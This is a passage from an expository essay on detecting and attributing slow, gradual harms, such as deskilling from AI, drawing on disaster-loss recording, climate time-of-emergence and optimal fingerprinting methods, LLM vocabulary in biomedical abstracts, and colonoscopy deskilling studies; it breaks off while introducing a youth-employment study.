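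Measuring losses also requires a starting point. The expert group measures lost production by comparing output before and after the event, but a slow process has no obvious "before". If a district harvests 100 tonnes a year and the harvest then shrinks by two tonnes every year for a decade, the yearly loss against the original harvest rises from two tonnes to 20, for a total of 110 tonnes. A statistician who fills in the form each year using the previous year's harvest as the baseline would record a loss of two tonnes each time, or 20 in all, and miss about four-fifths of the total.

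The impact tables cover deaths, injuries, displacement, lost jobs and lost days of school or work, as well as damage to assets, lost production and extra costs. They exclude long-term human consequences such as greater poverty, shorter lives, fewer years of schooling and chronic illness. The expert group points out that wider social and economic conditions often influence these outcomes, so it would be hard to say how much one disaster contributed to them. Excluding them is reasonable for a flood, but it leaves out much of what matters when a process does most of its harm through such consequences.

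### Recording without a threshold

UNDRR, the UN Development Programme and the World Meteorological Organization have built a recording system that countries can run themselves. UNDRR's *Experts agree on advancing impact assessment of slow-onset events* reports on a November 2023 workshop held for the system's design. It lists familiar difficulties, namely that slow-onset events lack thresholds, baselines, and clear start and end times.

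The system, DELTA Resilience, has no minimum threshold, so a country can record a disaster however small or gradual it is. It keeps hazards and losses in separate records, linked by unique identifiers. UNDRR's *Disaster losses and damages tracking* counts 35 countries introducing it in October 2026 and another 11 preparing to. The system is meant to cover some non-economic losses, such as those to ecosystems, and to be consistent with the statistical framework, which UNDRR still describes as forthcoming.

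Separate records of hazards and losses suit slow hazards. A weather service can log a drought month by month while a farm ministry independently logs dead cattle. The database can then link one hazard to many losses, or several hazards to one loss. But a link is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever made it. Removing the threshold also does not guarantee that anyone will report small losses, and a country that begins to record losses it used to ignore will seem to suffer more disasters each year. The new system could easily reproduce the biases of EM-DAT in its first decade.

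### What counts as an AI incident

Researchers and journalists have built similar databases for AI, but their definitions make slow harm harder to record than EM-DAT's do. Two of the main databases are the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). Both treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC more narrowly defines it as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger')" that becomes public. Drought could enter EM-DAT because its criteria are based on how many people a disaster hurt, but a gradual loss of skill doesn't meet AIAAIC's definition, however many people it hurts, because it isn't sudden.

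Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, searched both collections and identified 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of output, who was harmed, the kind of harm and what had gone wrong. They practised together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case.

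Li and colleagues warn that harms that accumulate without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in incident data. Their examples are the devaluation and loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which can only be measured over months or years. An individual incident may be a symptom of a longer process. When a model copies an artist's work, the incident is a copyright violation, and many such cases may lower the value of human artists over time.

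Li and colleagues derive this warning from the definitions. Their study shows that the absence of slow harms from an incident database is not evidence that they are rare. It does not estimate how many slow harms the databases have missed, because the researchers did not search for them.

The OECD defines an AI incident more broadly, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. "Circumstance" could plausibly cover a hospital whose staff have lost the ability to work without AI, once patients have been harmed as a result. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor partly because the definition is so broad, and partly because software compiles the monitor from public reports. News outlets tend to report the day a system fails, so even a broad definition may produce a list of sudden events.

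The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", meaning those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A nurse's gradual loss of skill is not itself on the list. A death that results from it might qualify, but the report would be about the death, and an investigator would have to discover the years of lost practice that led to it.

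### A yearly entry for a declining skill

A health ministry might try to use the UN's draft format to record a national decline like the one in the earlier example, where hospital staff lose practice at triage (deciding which patients to treat first) because AI does it for them. The figures are again invented. Every hospital in the country adopts the software in 2027. From 2029 the ministry holds a yearly drill in which nurses sort test cases with the software off. They make serious mistakes with 8% of the cases in 2029 and with 14% in 2032. During an outage in 2032, nurses have to sort 3,000 real patients unaided. They make serious mistakes with 420, and 42 of those patients are injured as a result. At the 2029 error rate, they would have made serious mistakes with 240 patients and, in proportion, 24 would have been injured.

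| Field | Entry for 2032 | Can the ministry fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Technological | Yes, though "societal" is also defensible |
| Occurrences | 1 | Yes, under the rule for events that persist |
| Disaster | Undecided | Only after choosing national criteria |
| Start date | 2027 or 2029 | Only by convention |
| Deaths | 0 | Yes, from hospital records |
| Injured | 18 | Only as an estimate (42 minus 24) |
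| Lost jobs, school days and workdays | 0 | Yes |
| Damage to assets | Blank | No, because skill is not among the listed assets |
| Lost services | Blank | Not without figures for normal service |
| Additional costs | $2 million for refresher courses | Yes, from invoices |
| Decline in unaided skill | 8% to 14% mistakes | No field, so it goes in the metadata |

The ministry can fill in a fair amount of the form, but the form has no separate field for the one number that describes the process.

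Some injuries may be counted twice, because the outage and the loss of skill are recorded as separate events. The outage's entry will show all 42 injured patients. If the entry for lost skill shows 18, the total will be 60, although only 42 people were hurt. The draft allows an adjustment for people affected by more than one event, here −18. This requires knowing who those people are, and nobody can say which 18 of the 42 would have avoided injury had the nurses been in better practice. The ministry could instead attribute every injury to the outage, since the draft permits a practical choice where causes are hard to separate, but the database would then show no injuries from the decline in skill.

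With no outage next year, the nurses' error rate could reach 16% and every injury field would still be zero. Anyone looking only at the impact figures would conclude that the problem had gone away.

The start date is also uncertain. The software arrived in 2027, but nobody knows whether skill began to fall then. The ministry first measured skill in 2029, by which time some of the decline may already have happened. Entering 2027 as the start date would assume that the software caused the decline, which an investigator might later want to use the database to test. It would be safer to record the date of the first measurement, label it as such, and leave the onset blank, as CRED does with the month and day of a drought.

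A more basic objection is that the entry counts only harm, because the draft restricts its impact statistics to negative effects and leaves positive ones to separate analysis. If the software lowers the rate of serious mistakes by one percentage point among a million ordinary patients, it prevents 10,000 mistakes in a year, compared with 180 extra during the outage. An entry that is correct in every field could therefore still badly mislead readers about AI triage.

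All this suggests that declining skill should be recorded outside the events table. The same draft has separate statistics for coping capacity, and a yearly drill score would fit much better there, because lost skill is lost capacity. The ministry would enter the outage as an event, keep the drill scores as a continuous series, and link the two with an identifier, much as DELTA Resilience links hazards to losses. That would avoid most of the double counting and remove the need to date the start of the decline.

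It would not prevent a false trend. If 20 hospitals ran the drill in the first year and 200 ran it four years later, the number reporting poor scores could rise tenfold without any nurse getting worse. To avoid this, the ministry would have to give equally difficult tests to comparable nurses in the same hospitals each year and exclude new hospitals from the comparison. Such measurements are feasible, since researchers have already compared how well endoscopists work unaided before and after their clinics introduced AI. But a ministry that starts testing in 2029 cannot measure how its nurses performed in 2026.

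## Time of emergence: when a trend stands out from normal variation

A ministry that drills its nurses every year will see their scores vary even if their skill hasn't changed. One year's group may be tired, or the test cases may suit them. A rise in serious mistakes from 8% to 14% over three years could reflect declining skill or chance. Climate scientists faced the same problem in the 1930s, when temperatures were rising locally and globally but nobody could yet tell whether this was a lasting trend or a natural fluctuation.

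### Signal, noise and baseline

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary of its sixth assessment report, gives the definitions of signal and noise that climate scientists now use. The *signal* is the change of interest, and the *noise* is the size of the natural or internal variations around it, such as the swings El Niño causes. Climate scientists measure both against a baseline that usually covers at least 20 years.

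*Detection* means demonstrating that something has changed in a defined statistical sense, without explaining why. The IPCC counts a change as detected if internal variability alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example with a probability below 10%. *Emergence* happens when the signal-to-noise ratio passes a chosen threshold, often 1 or 2, and the *time of emergence* is the date when this happens in a particular region. The IPCC glossary uses "time of emergence" only for signals that people have caused, so using the term implies a claim about attribution.

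The threshold makes a large difference. If yearly temperatures follow a normal distribution, then at an S/N of 1 an average year is as warm as only one year in six used to be. At an S/N of 2, it is as warm as only one year in 44 used to be. For this reason, the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 01* recommends stating the S/N level at which a signal has emerged.

A signal can also appear and then vanish. Some of the 100 runs of one climate model showed global temperature falling over 11 years, although all of them warmed in the long term. In regional records, variability can hide a trend for more than 20 years. For this reason, when Mahlstein (2012) looked for emergence in observed data, it also tested the following decades at each place to check that the signal persisted.

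### Why the tropics came first

Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, estimated when warming would emerge around the world, using 15 climate models. To find the signal, they took each place's simulated temperature from 1950 to 2099 and regressed it on a smoothed curve of the same model's global temperature:

S(t) = a × T(t) + b

Here T is the smoothed global temperature, and a is how many degrees the place warms for each degree of global warming. All changes are measured from the 1986–2005 average.

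The noise N is the standard deviation of temperature from one year to the next in a control run, which simulates the climate under constant pre-industrial conditions. The time of emergence is the first year in which S/N exceeds the threshold.

In the paper's projections, S/N passes 1 in many tropical regions within about a decade of publication and passes 2 before 2030. Many places outside the tropics do not reach 2 until after 2060. Observations since the nineteenth century show the same order, and the IPCC has high confidence that temperature changes emerged earlier in the tropics.

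The Arctic has warmed the most, but its temperatures also vary the most from year to year, which lowers its signal-to-noise ratio (S/N). In an invented example, a tropical region that has warmed by 1°C and normally varies by 0.3°C has an S/N of 3.3, while a northern region that has warmed by 2°C and varies by 1.2°C has an S/N of only 1.7.

Hawkins and Sutton argue that the ratio of warming to normal variation often matters more than the warming itself, because people, crops and ecosystems are adapted to the range of conditions they are used to. On this view, the ratio indicates how harmful the warming is as well as how easy it is to detect. That need not hold in other fields. Patients, for example, are not adapted to fluctuations in their doctor's skill, so if a doctor starts to miss more tumours, they are worse off even if the change is well within the normal range.

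The dates are very uncertain, differing between models by at least 30 years in every region examined and by as much as 60 in some. The models differed in noise as well as warming, with estimates of variability varying by up to a factor of three. Earlier studies had measured noise as the variability of 20-year averages, which is smaller and gives earlier dates. The dates were even more uncertain in the scenario with the lowest emissions, because when a harm grows slowly, a small change in its course or in the threshold can greatly change when it crosses that threshold.

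### How long the record has to be

A planner who is about to start measuring something needs to know how many years it will take to detect a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived a formula for monthly data on such things as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. They assumed a straight-line trend plus noise, in which each month's noise may resemble the previous month's. After n years, the standard deviation of the estimated trend is approximately

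(s / n^(3/2)) × √((1 + r)/(1 − r))

where s is the standard deviation of the monthly noise and r is its correlation from one month to the next. They accept a trend as real if the estimate is more than twice this value. For a 90% chance of passing that test, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times as large as the standard deviation. Two of the 3.3 come from the test itself. The other 1.3 is a margin for bad luck, since one estimate in ten falls at least that far short. If w is the trend per year, solving for n gives

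n = [3.3 × (s/w) × √((1 + r)/(1 − r))]^(2/3)

With s = 1, w = 0.1 and r = 0, n is 33^(2/3), or about 10 years. With r = 0.5, the square root is 1.73 and n rises to about 15. Correlation lengthens the wait because high months tend to follow high months. These runs look like trends, so an analyst who ignores the correlation will be too confident that a trend is real.

Trends take longer to detect in the many social statistics that appear only once a year. If yearly values have the same noise and trend as monthly ones, the slope is less precise and n grows by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, so the 10 years become 24. Suppose the ministry's mistake rate is rising by two percentage points a year, while the yearly scores vary by two points for other reasons. The ministry would need roughly five years of drills to detect the trend, so the rise from 8% to 14% would not be enough to establish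 it. Monthly drills would cut this to a little over two years, provided each was as large as the yearly one.

A trend can be detected before or after it emerges. If yearly values are uncorrelated, a trend of a tenth of the noise per year reaches an S/N of 2 after 20 years and takes about 24 years to detect with 90% probability. A trend of a fiftieth of the noise per year reaches an S/N of 2 after 100 years but takes about 69 years to detect with the same probability. As *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge* points out, a fixed S/N threshold does not correspond to any particular level of statistical significance.

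The formula shows that steep trends take much less data to detect, which partly answers the worry that AI may change society too fast for methods that need decades of records. With monthly measurements and uncorrelated noise, seven years of data are enough to detect a yearly change about a fifth as large as the noise, and two or three years are enough if the yearly change is as large as the noise.

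Choosing where to measure also helps detect a trend sooner. Weatherhead and colleagues compared 14 American stations that recorded ultraviolet radiation. A trend of 5% per decade would take 16 years to detect in Tucson, where the noise is low, and 20 in Detroit. But they expected a larger trend in the north, so detecting the expected trends would take 26 years in Detroit and 30 in Tucson.

### What goes wrong

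All of this assumes a baseline from before the change began. Hawkins and Sutton could simulate a world without greenhouse warming, but someone with only real measurements may start measuring after the change has begun, like the ministry with its drills. If a trend of 0.1 per year has been under way for 20 years, the average of those years already includes one unit of change, so an analyst who uses it as the baseline will understate the signal by ten years of trend.

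Instruments change too. Suppose a new instrument reads higher than the old one by an amount d, and the analyst doesn't correct for it. If a fraction f of an n-year record came from the old instrument and the noise is uncorrelated, the false trend is about

6d × f(1 − f)/n

A shift of one unit halfway through a ten-year record therefore produces a false trend of 0.15 per year, which is larger than the true trend of 0.1 in the earlier example. The analyst can estimate the shift along with the trend, but detecting the trend then takes about 50% longer if the shift comes halfway through the record. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while reduces this extra time. A new edition of a skills test is also a change of instrument, and the old and new editions can be run side by side in the same way.

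Testing many series for trends produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, about five of every 100 unrelated series with no trend will look significant on average. With 20 such series, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A research group that tracks dozens of possible signs of dependence on AI and publishes only the ones that moved will probably have something to report even if dependence hasn't changed.

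Finally, a trend can cause harm before it is detectable. In the ten-year example, the trend becomes detectable when the series has moved by a full unit of noise. If the tolerable change was half a unit, the series passed that level after five years. Failing to detect a trend in a short record is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Words in biomedical abstracts

The effect of AI on scientific writing stood out from normal variation unusually quickly. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues searched 15.1 million abstracts published since 2010 for traces of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during COVID-19. For each of 26,657 words, they extended the line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies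 to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency that year. They left 2023 out of the baseline because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have affected it.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

In a search through so many words, some will look unusual by chance, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same search on every year from 2013 to 2023. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by as much as one percentage point. COVID-19 then led to up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them content words such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, nearly all of them style words.

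With over a million abstracts a year, sampling error in a word's frequency is at most about 0.05 percentage points. Changes in fashion and subject matter add more variation, which can be measured by searching abstracts from earlier years. The signal was unmistakable within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

Kobak and colleagues combined words into sets and estimated that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. A set of 291 rare words and a separate set of ten common ones gave almost the same figure. The figure is a lower bound because an LLM can process an abstract without adding any of these words.

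Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, later produced a tighter estimate from nearly 1.2 million full papers. Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word, h the share expected if people wrote everything themselves, m the share among papers written with an LLM, and β the fraction of papers written that way. Then

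q = (1 − β)h + βm

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts (q), against an expected 33% (h), so β was at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. With a large set of words, m approaches 1 and the bound approaches the true value of β. On this basis, 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing.

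Holzwarth and colleagues set their baseline by extending a line fitted to 2018–2022, which they acknowledge becomes less reliable each year. People may also pick up LLM vocabulary in their own writing or deliberately avoid it, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be small compared with direct use of LLMs, and their estimates broadly agree with surveys of researchers.

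These studies detect LLM use but don't measure dependence or harm. A researcher who has an LLM polish a paper's English may write just as well without it. But if nine in ten papers show traces of an LLM, readers can no longer tell from journals how well biomedical researchers write on their own.

### Doctors working without AI

Lost skill is closer to the harm in question, but the evidence for it is much noisier. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. It measured their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

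At the end of 2021, the four Polish centres in the study introduced AI that points out such growths. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at the examinations done without AI and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.69.

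Random assignment made the examinations without AI comparable with those done with it in the same months, but not with the earlier ones. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations for the fall. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher rates. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but a centre's rate will tend to fall after an unusually good three months anyway.

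In climate science terms, the study has a signal but hardly any estimate of the noise. Its confidence interval covers only sampling error, which is about 2.3 points for the difference between the two periods. If the centres' underlying rates also varied together by two points from one quarter to the next, the total noise in the difference would be about 3.6 points, and the fall would be only 1.6 times the noise. Two periods are too few to show whether the rates vary that much.

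A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis but is less well validated. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so there was no clear loss of skill.

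Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade after doctors stop using AI. Even if so, a hospital that keeps using AI would still be exposed to the loss during an outage. The interval in the Norwegian study is also consistent with a modest lasting decline.

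The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it, mostly because of a change in who did the examinations. Three doctors who had started below the group's average did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the final phase. If each doctor had done the same share of examinations as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%. Pedersen and colleagues' model, which allows for differences between doctors, gave an odds ratio of 1.03, or practically no change.

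Weatherhead's formula can estimate how long monitoring would take to detect a decline. Suppose doctors who together do 265 unaided examinations a month, about the Polish number, start with an adenoma detection rate of 28.4% and lose one percentage point a year. Sampling error alone makes the monthly rate vary by about 2.8 points, so detecting the decline would take (3.3 × 2.8)^(2/3), or about 4.4 years. By then, they would have missed adenomas in roughly 300 patients who would have been diagnosed at the starting rate. A single clinic with 50 unaided examinations a month would need nearly eight years. Any real variation between months would make detection take longer.

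### What to measure while it is still possible

Some baselines can still be measured later because the records survive. Libraries hold millions of abstracts from before 2022, which anyone can reanalyze with better methods. Where schools have kept handwritten scripts from supervised exams, these provide a similar baseline for ordinary writing and reasoning. Measurement is urgent for skills that leave no record when people use them, in places where AI is spreading but has not yet reached everyone.

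Diagnosis is one of these. A clinic that uses AI in every examination no longer has an unaided detection rate, so the series ends just as it becomes useful. Assigning a small random share of examinations to be done without AI would continue it. This could put patients at risk if AI improves detection, but the Norwegian results suggest that the risk depends on the doctor. AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it, and made no clear difference to the experienced doctors' rate. Experienced doctors could therefore supply an unaided series at less risk to patients, although it would not show whether newcomers ever acquire the skill. Newcomers could be tested more safely on recorded examinations with known findings. Doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, but that matters less if the effect is the same every year.

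The same reasoning applies to nurses who sort patients during an outage and to programmers who have to find a fault without an assistant. For judgements such as whether to grant a loan, an employer could have staff record their own decision on a random sample of cases before they see the AI's recommendation. That would show what people decide unaided and how often they change their minds after seeing the recommendation. New trainees and students need a separate series, because someone who learns the job with AI has no earlier performance to compare with. They should be compared with people who are training without it now.

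Several rounds of tests are needed before AI arrives, because a single measurement gives no estimate of normal variation. A clinic that plans to adopt AI in a year could test the same doctors every month until then, using equally difficult cases. It would then have twelve baseline values, compared with the single three-month period in the Polish study.

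## Attribution: showing what caused a gradual change

A clinic with twelve months of baseline scores may be able to show that its doctors have become worse at working unaided since it adopted AI, but this doesn't show that AI was the cause, because longer shifts, different patients or the retirement of a good teacher could have had the same effect. *Attribution* means separating such causes and estimating how much each contributed. Climate scientists have a well-developed method for attributing gradual changes, but it requires a model of the world without the suspected cause, and nobody has such a model for AI.

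### Fingerprints and scaling factors

Several things change the Earth's temperature, each in a characteristic pattern that climate scientists call its *fingerprint*. A large volcanic eruption cools the planet for a year or two. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, the layer above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

The most widely used method, *optimal fingerprinting*, is a multiple linear regression, as *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025) explains. Much of the later work builds on Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*. The procedure has four steps:

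1. Run a climate model several times with only one driver changing, and average the runs. This gives x₁, the predicted response at each place and time. Do the same for each of the other drivers.
2. Estimate the noise from the fluctuations in a control run, in which no driver changes.
3. Regress the observations y on the predicted responses: y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + noise.
4. Interpret the coefficients b, which are called *scaling factors*.

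The method is "optimal" because it gives less weight to measurements with more noise. If the columns of a matrix X are the predicted responses and C is the covariance matrix of the noise, the estimate is

b = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

A scaling factor is the number by which researchers must multiply a model's response to a driver to match the observations. If the factor's confidence interval lies entirely above zero, they have detected the response to that driver. If the interval also includes one, the modelled response is about the right size. A factor of 1.3 would mean that the real climate responded 30% more strongly than the model.

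Researchers used to attribute a change to a driver only if the confidence interval for the driver's scaling factor included one. According to *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming* (2016), many now accept an interval that excludes one if they can explain the mismatch. They also have to rule out other plausible causes, and the regression can't do this alone because it tests only the drivers researchers include.

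### An example with two drivers

Suppose a model predicts that greenhouse gases have warmed the lower atmosphere by 1°C and cooled the stratosphere by 1°C, and that a brighter sun has warmed both by 1°C. Instruments show that the lower atmosphere has warmed by 0.9°C and the stratosphere has cooled by 0.7°C. In the control run, each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2°C. With g for the gases and s for the sun, the scaling factors have to satisfy

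0.9 = g + s
−0.7 = −g + s

The solution is g = 0.8 and s = 0.1. Each has a standard error of 0.2/√2, or 0.14, so the 95% intervals are about 0.5 to 1.1 for the gases and −0.2 to 0.4 for the sun. The effect of the gases is detected, and the model predicted its size about right. The effect of the sun is not detected, and the model's prediction for it was too large.

Suppose the only instruments are two surface thermometers, one on land and one at sea. The model predicts that the gases warm the land by 1.2°C and the sea by 0.8°C, while the sun warms both by 1°C. If the thermometers show warming of 1.06°C on land and 0.74°C at sea, the solution is again 0.8 for the gases and 0.1 for the sun. But the standard errors are now about 0.7, so the intervals run from −0.6 to 2.2 for the gases and from −1.3 to 1.5 for the sun. Neither effect is detected, because both intervals include zero.

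These thermometers are just as accurate as the earlier instruments. The difference is that the two predicted patterns are now *collinear*, or nearly proportional to each other. If r is the correlation between two patterns, calculated here without subtracting their means, the overlap multiplies the standard errors by

1/√(1 − r²)

This factor is 1.25 when r is 0.6, 2.3 when r is 0.9, and about 5 in the thermometer example, where r is 0.98. Offsetting a factor of 5 would take about 25 times as many independent measurements of the same kind. A single measurement in the stratosphere, where the two patterns have opposite signs, would help far more.

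The two factors still sum to 0.9, with a margin of only about 0.3. The thermometer record therefore shows quite precisely how much the surface has warmed, but provides almost no evidence of which driver caused the warming.

### How much people have warmed the planet

The IPCC's sixth assessment estimated human-caused warming with several methods, including fingerprinting. According to *Human Influence on the Climate System* (2021), people warmed the planet's surface by about 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. The likely range was 0.8 to 1.3°C, while natural drivers changed the temperature by no more than 0.1°C in either direction.

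The IPCC was less certain about the separate human drivers than about their combined effect. Greenhouse gases had probably warmed the surface by 1.0 to 2.0°C, and other human drivers, mainly particles in polluted air, had probably cooled it by up to 0.8°C. The range for the gases alone is twice as wide as the range for all human drivers together. Industry emitted the gases and the particles over much the same period, so a model with strong warming and strong cooling can fit the record about as well as one with less of both. The IPCC therefore ran its regressions once with all human drivers combined and once with greenhouse gases separate from the rest.

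The estimates have risen since then. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and was increasing by 0.27°C per decade.

The IPCC concluded that human influence was very likely (a probability of at least 90%) the main driver of sea-level rise since at least 1971. It assessed the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers and changes at the surface of the ice sheets separately, then combined the results. The conclusion applies to the global average. At a particular port, sinking land may account for much of the apparent rise. Attributing a single flood to warming, or a share of the warming to one company, requires further steps.

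### McKitrick's criticism

In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick published a paper in *Climate Dynamics* that rejected the statistical basis of optimal fingerprinting. His plain-language version, *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed* (2021), concentrates on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which sets conditions under which a regression gives estimates that are right on average and as precise as possible. One condition is that the noise has the same variance throughout, which the weighting by C is meant to ensure. Another is that the noise is unrelated to the predicted patterns. If the analyst omits a cause whose pattern resembles that of greenhouse gases, the coefficient for the gases will include its effect. McKitrick objected that Allen and Tett omitted the second condition and that later researchers never tested it.

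McKitrick also considered the method circular. The noise estimate comes from climate models that assume greenhouse gases have a strong effect, so he argued that researchers can't use it to test whether the gases have no effect. Allen and Tett had proposed a check that compares the variation the regression leaves unexplained with the noise in a second model. McKitrick said a regression can pass this check even if it omits an important cause.

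McKitrick reports that an earlier draft also applied the method with nine climate models, and that the regressions routinely failed standard tests. When he applied standard remedies, the greenhouse signal was no longer detectable. The *Journal of Climate* rejected that draft after one reviewer and the editor objected to his alternative method, and the 2021 paper contains only the theoretical criticism.

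Myles Allen replied that newer methods had replaced the 1999 method. He compared the criticism to telling people to stop driving because of a fault in "the Model-T Ford" (quoted in McKitrick 2022). This only partly answers the criticism, because an omitted cause can distort the newer regressions too.

Hanyue Chen and colleagues gave a fuller reply in *A Review on the Optimal Fingerprinting Approach in Climate Change Studies* (2022). They concluded that the method survives much of the criticism if the control run is independent of the observations and yields a consistent estimate of the noise, meaning one that approaches the true value as data accumulate. The second condition is harder to satisfy. If a model fluctuates less than the real climate does, the confidence intervals will be too narrow and researchers will detect changes more often than they should. The charge of circularity is also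 less serious because the control run holds greenhouse gases constant and researchers use only its fluctuations. The models can still get those fluctuations wrong, but researchers can investigate whether they do.

The predicted patterns are averages of a limited number of noisy climate model runs, and noise in an explanatory variable pulls an ordinary regression coefficient towards zero. With a single pattern, the coefficient is multiplied on average by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true pattern and E is the variance of the error in it. If E is a quarter of V, a true coefficient of 1 is estimated as 0.8 on average. With ten times as many runs, the average estimate is about 0.98. Total least squares, which climate scientists adopted in the early 2000s, corrects for this shrinkage, but the analyst has to know how large the errors in the patterns are relative to those in the observations.

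McKitrick argued that total least squares usually corrects too much. In 2022 he simulated data for 200 locations 20,000 times and found that the method overstated the effect of greenhouse gases whenever they had an effect and the regression omitted another cause. *Climate attribution method overstates "fingerprints" of external forcing* (McKitrick, 2023) summarises a later paper, in which he noted that human and natural patterns in climate models have an average correlation of −0.6, and that total least squares can then find an effect where there is none. Two climate journals rejected the later paper before *Environmetrics*, a statistics journal, published it. By his account, a referee at each climate journal insisted that the ratio of errors is known, because it follows from the number of runs in the average. McKitrick answered that this holds only if the noise in each run is as large as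 the noise in the real climate.

Specialists have since accepted part of the criticism. According to *Optimal Fingerprinting with Estimating Equations*, the noise matrix is so hard to estimate that the usual estimates are less precise than researchers believed and their stated uncertainties are too small. In *Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a method designed to correct these problems and again found a human effect on global warming.

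McKitrick had reason to distrust the published error bars, but a better calculation still supports the main result. In 2021 he acknowledged that the earlier conclusions might be correct by chance. The case for human influence also rests on basic physics and long records from tree rings and ice cores, both cited in the IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. His point about omitted causes matters more outside climate science, where there is often no physical theory to limit what the missing cause could be.

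### Why deserts are harder than temperatures

Attributing an impact, such as the loss of pasture, takes at least one more step than attributing a change in climate. An investigator has to show that emissions changed the rainfall or the heat, and that this change, rather than something else, degraded the land. The UN convention on desertification defines desertification as land degradation in dry areas that results from various factors, including climatic variations and human activities. Land use and policy can therefore contribute to the damage along with climate.

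Drought and grazing can also interact. Suppose drought alone would remove 10% of a district's vegetation and heavier grazing alone would also remove 10%, but the two together would remove 40%, because plants that have been grazed short can't survive a dry year. Adding drought then removes 10% of the vegetation if the district is lightly grazed and 30% if it is heavily grazed. Both figures correctly describe the effect of drought. Optimal fingerprinting assumes there are no such interactions. *Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science* (2024) lists this among the method's three main assumptions, along with linear responses and noise that keeps the same character over time. These assumptions are reasonable approximations for global temperature but poor ones for a pasture.

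Attribution is also difficult because people respond to the climate. In a drought, herders may crowd their animals around the few wells that still have water, and the animals eat the surrounding land bare. An analyst who holds grazing constant will miss this part of the damage from drought. But if the herders came because the government had subsidised the wells, an analyst who ignores grazing will blame the drought for the effects of a policy. Whether to hold grazing constant depends on why the herders moved, which satellite images of vegetation do not show.

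Some gradual changes are much easier to attribute. The Soviet diversions that shrank the Aral Sea were enormous, and engineers could date them and measure how much water they took, so showing that they caused the sea's decline took little statistical analysis.

### Young workers as a test case

No one can simulate a society without AI, so researchers have no predicted responses or control run. Instead, they usually compare groups that are more exposed to AI with groups that are less exposed. The best-known example is youth employment, which bears on one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that people lose influence as employers stop needing their work.

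In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, using ratings based on GPT-4.

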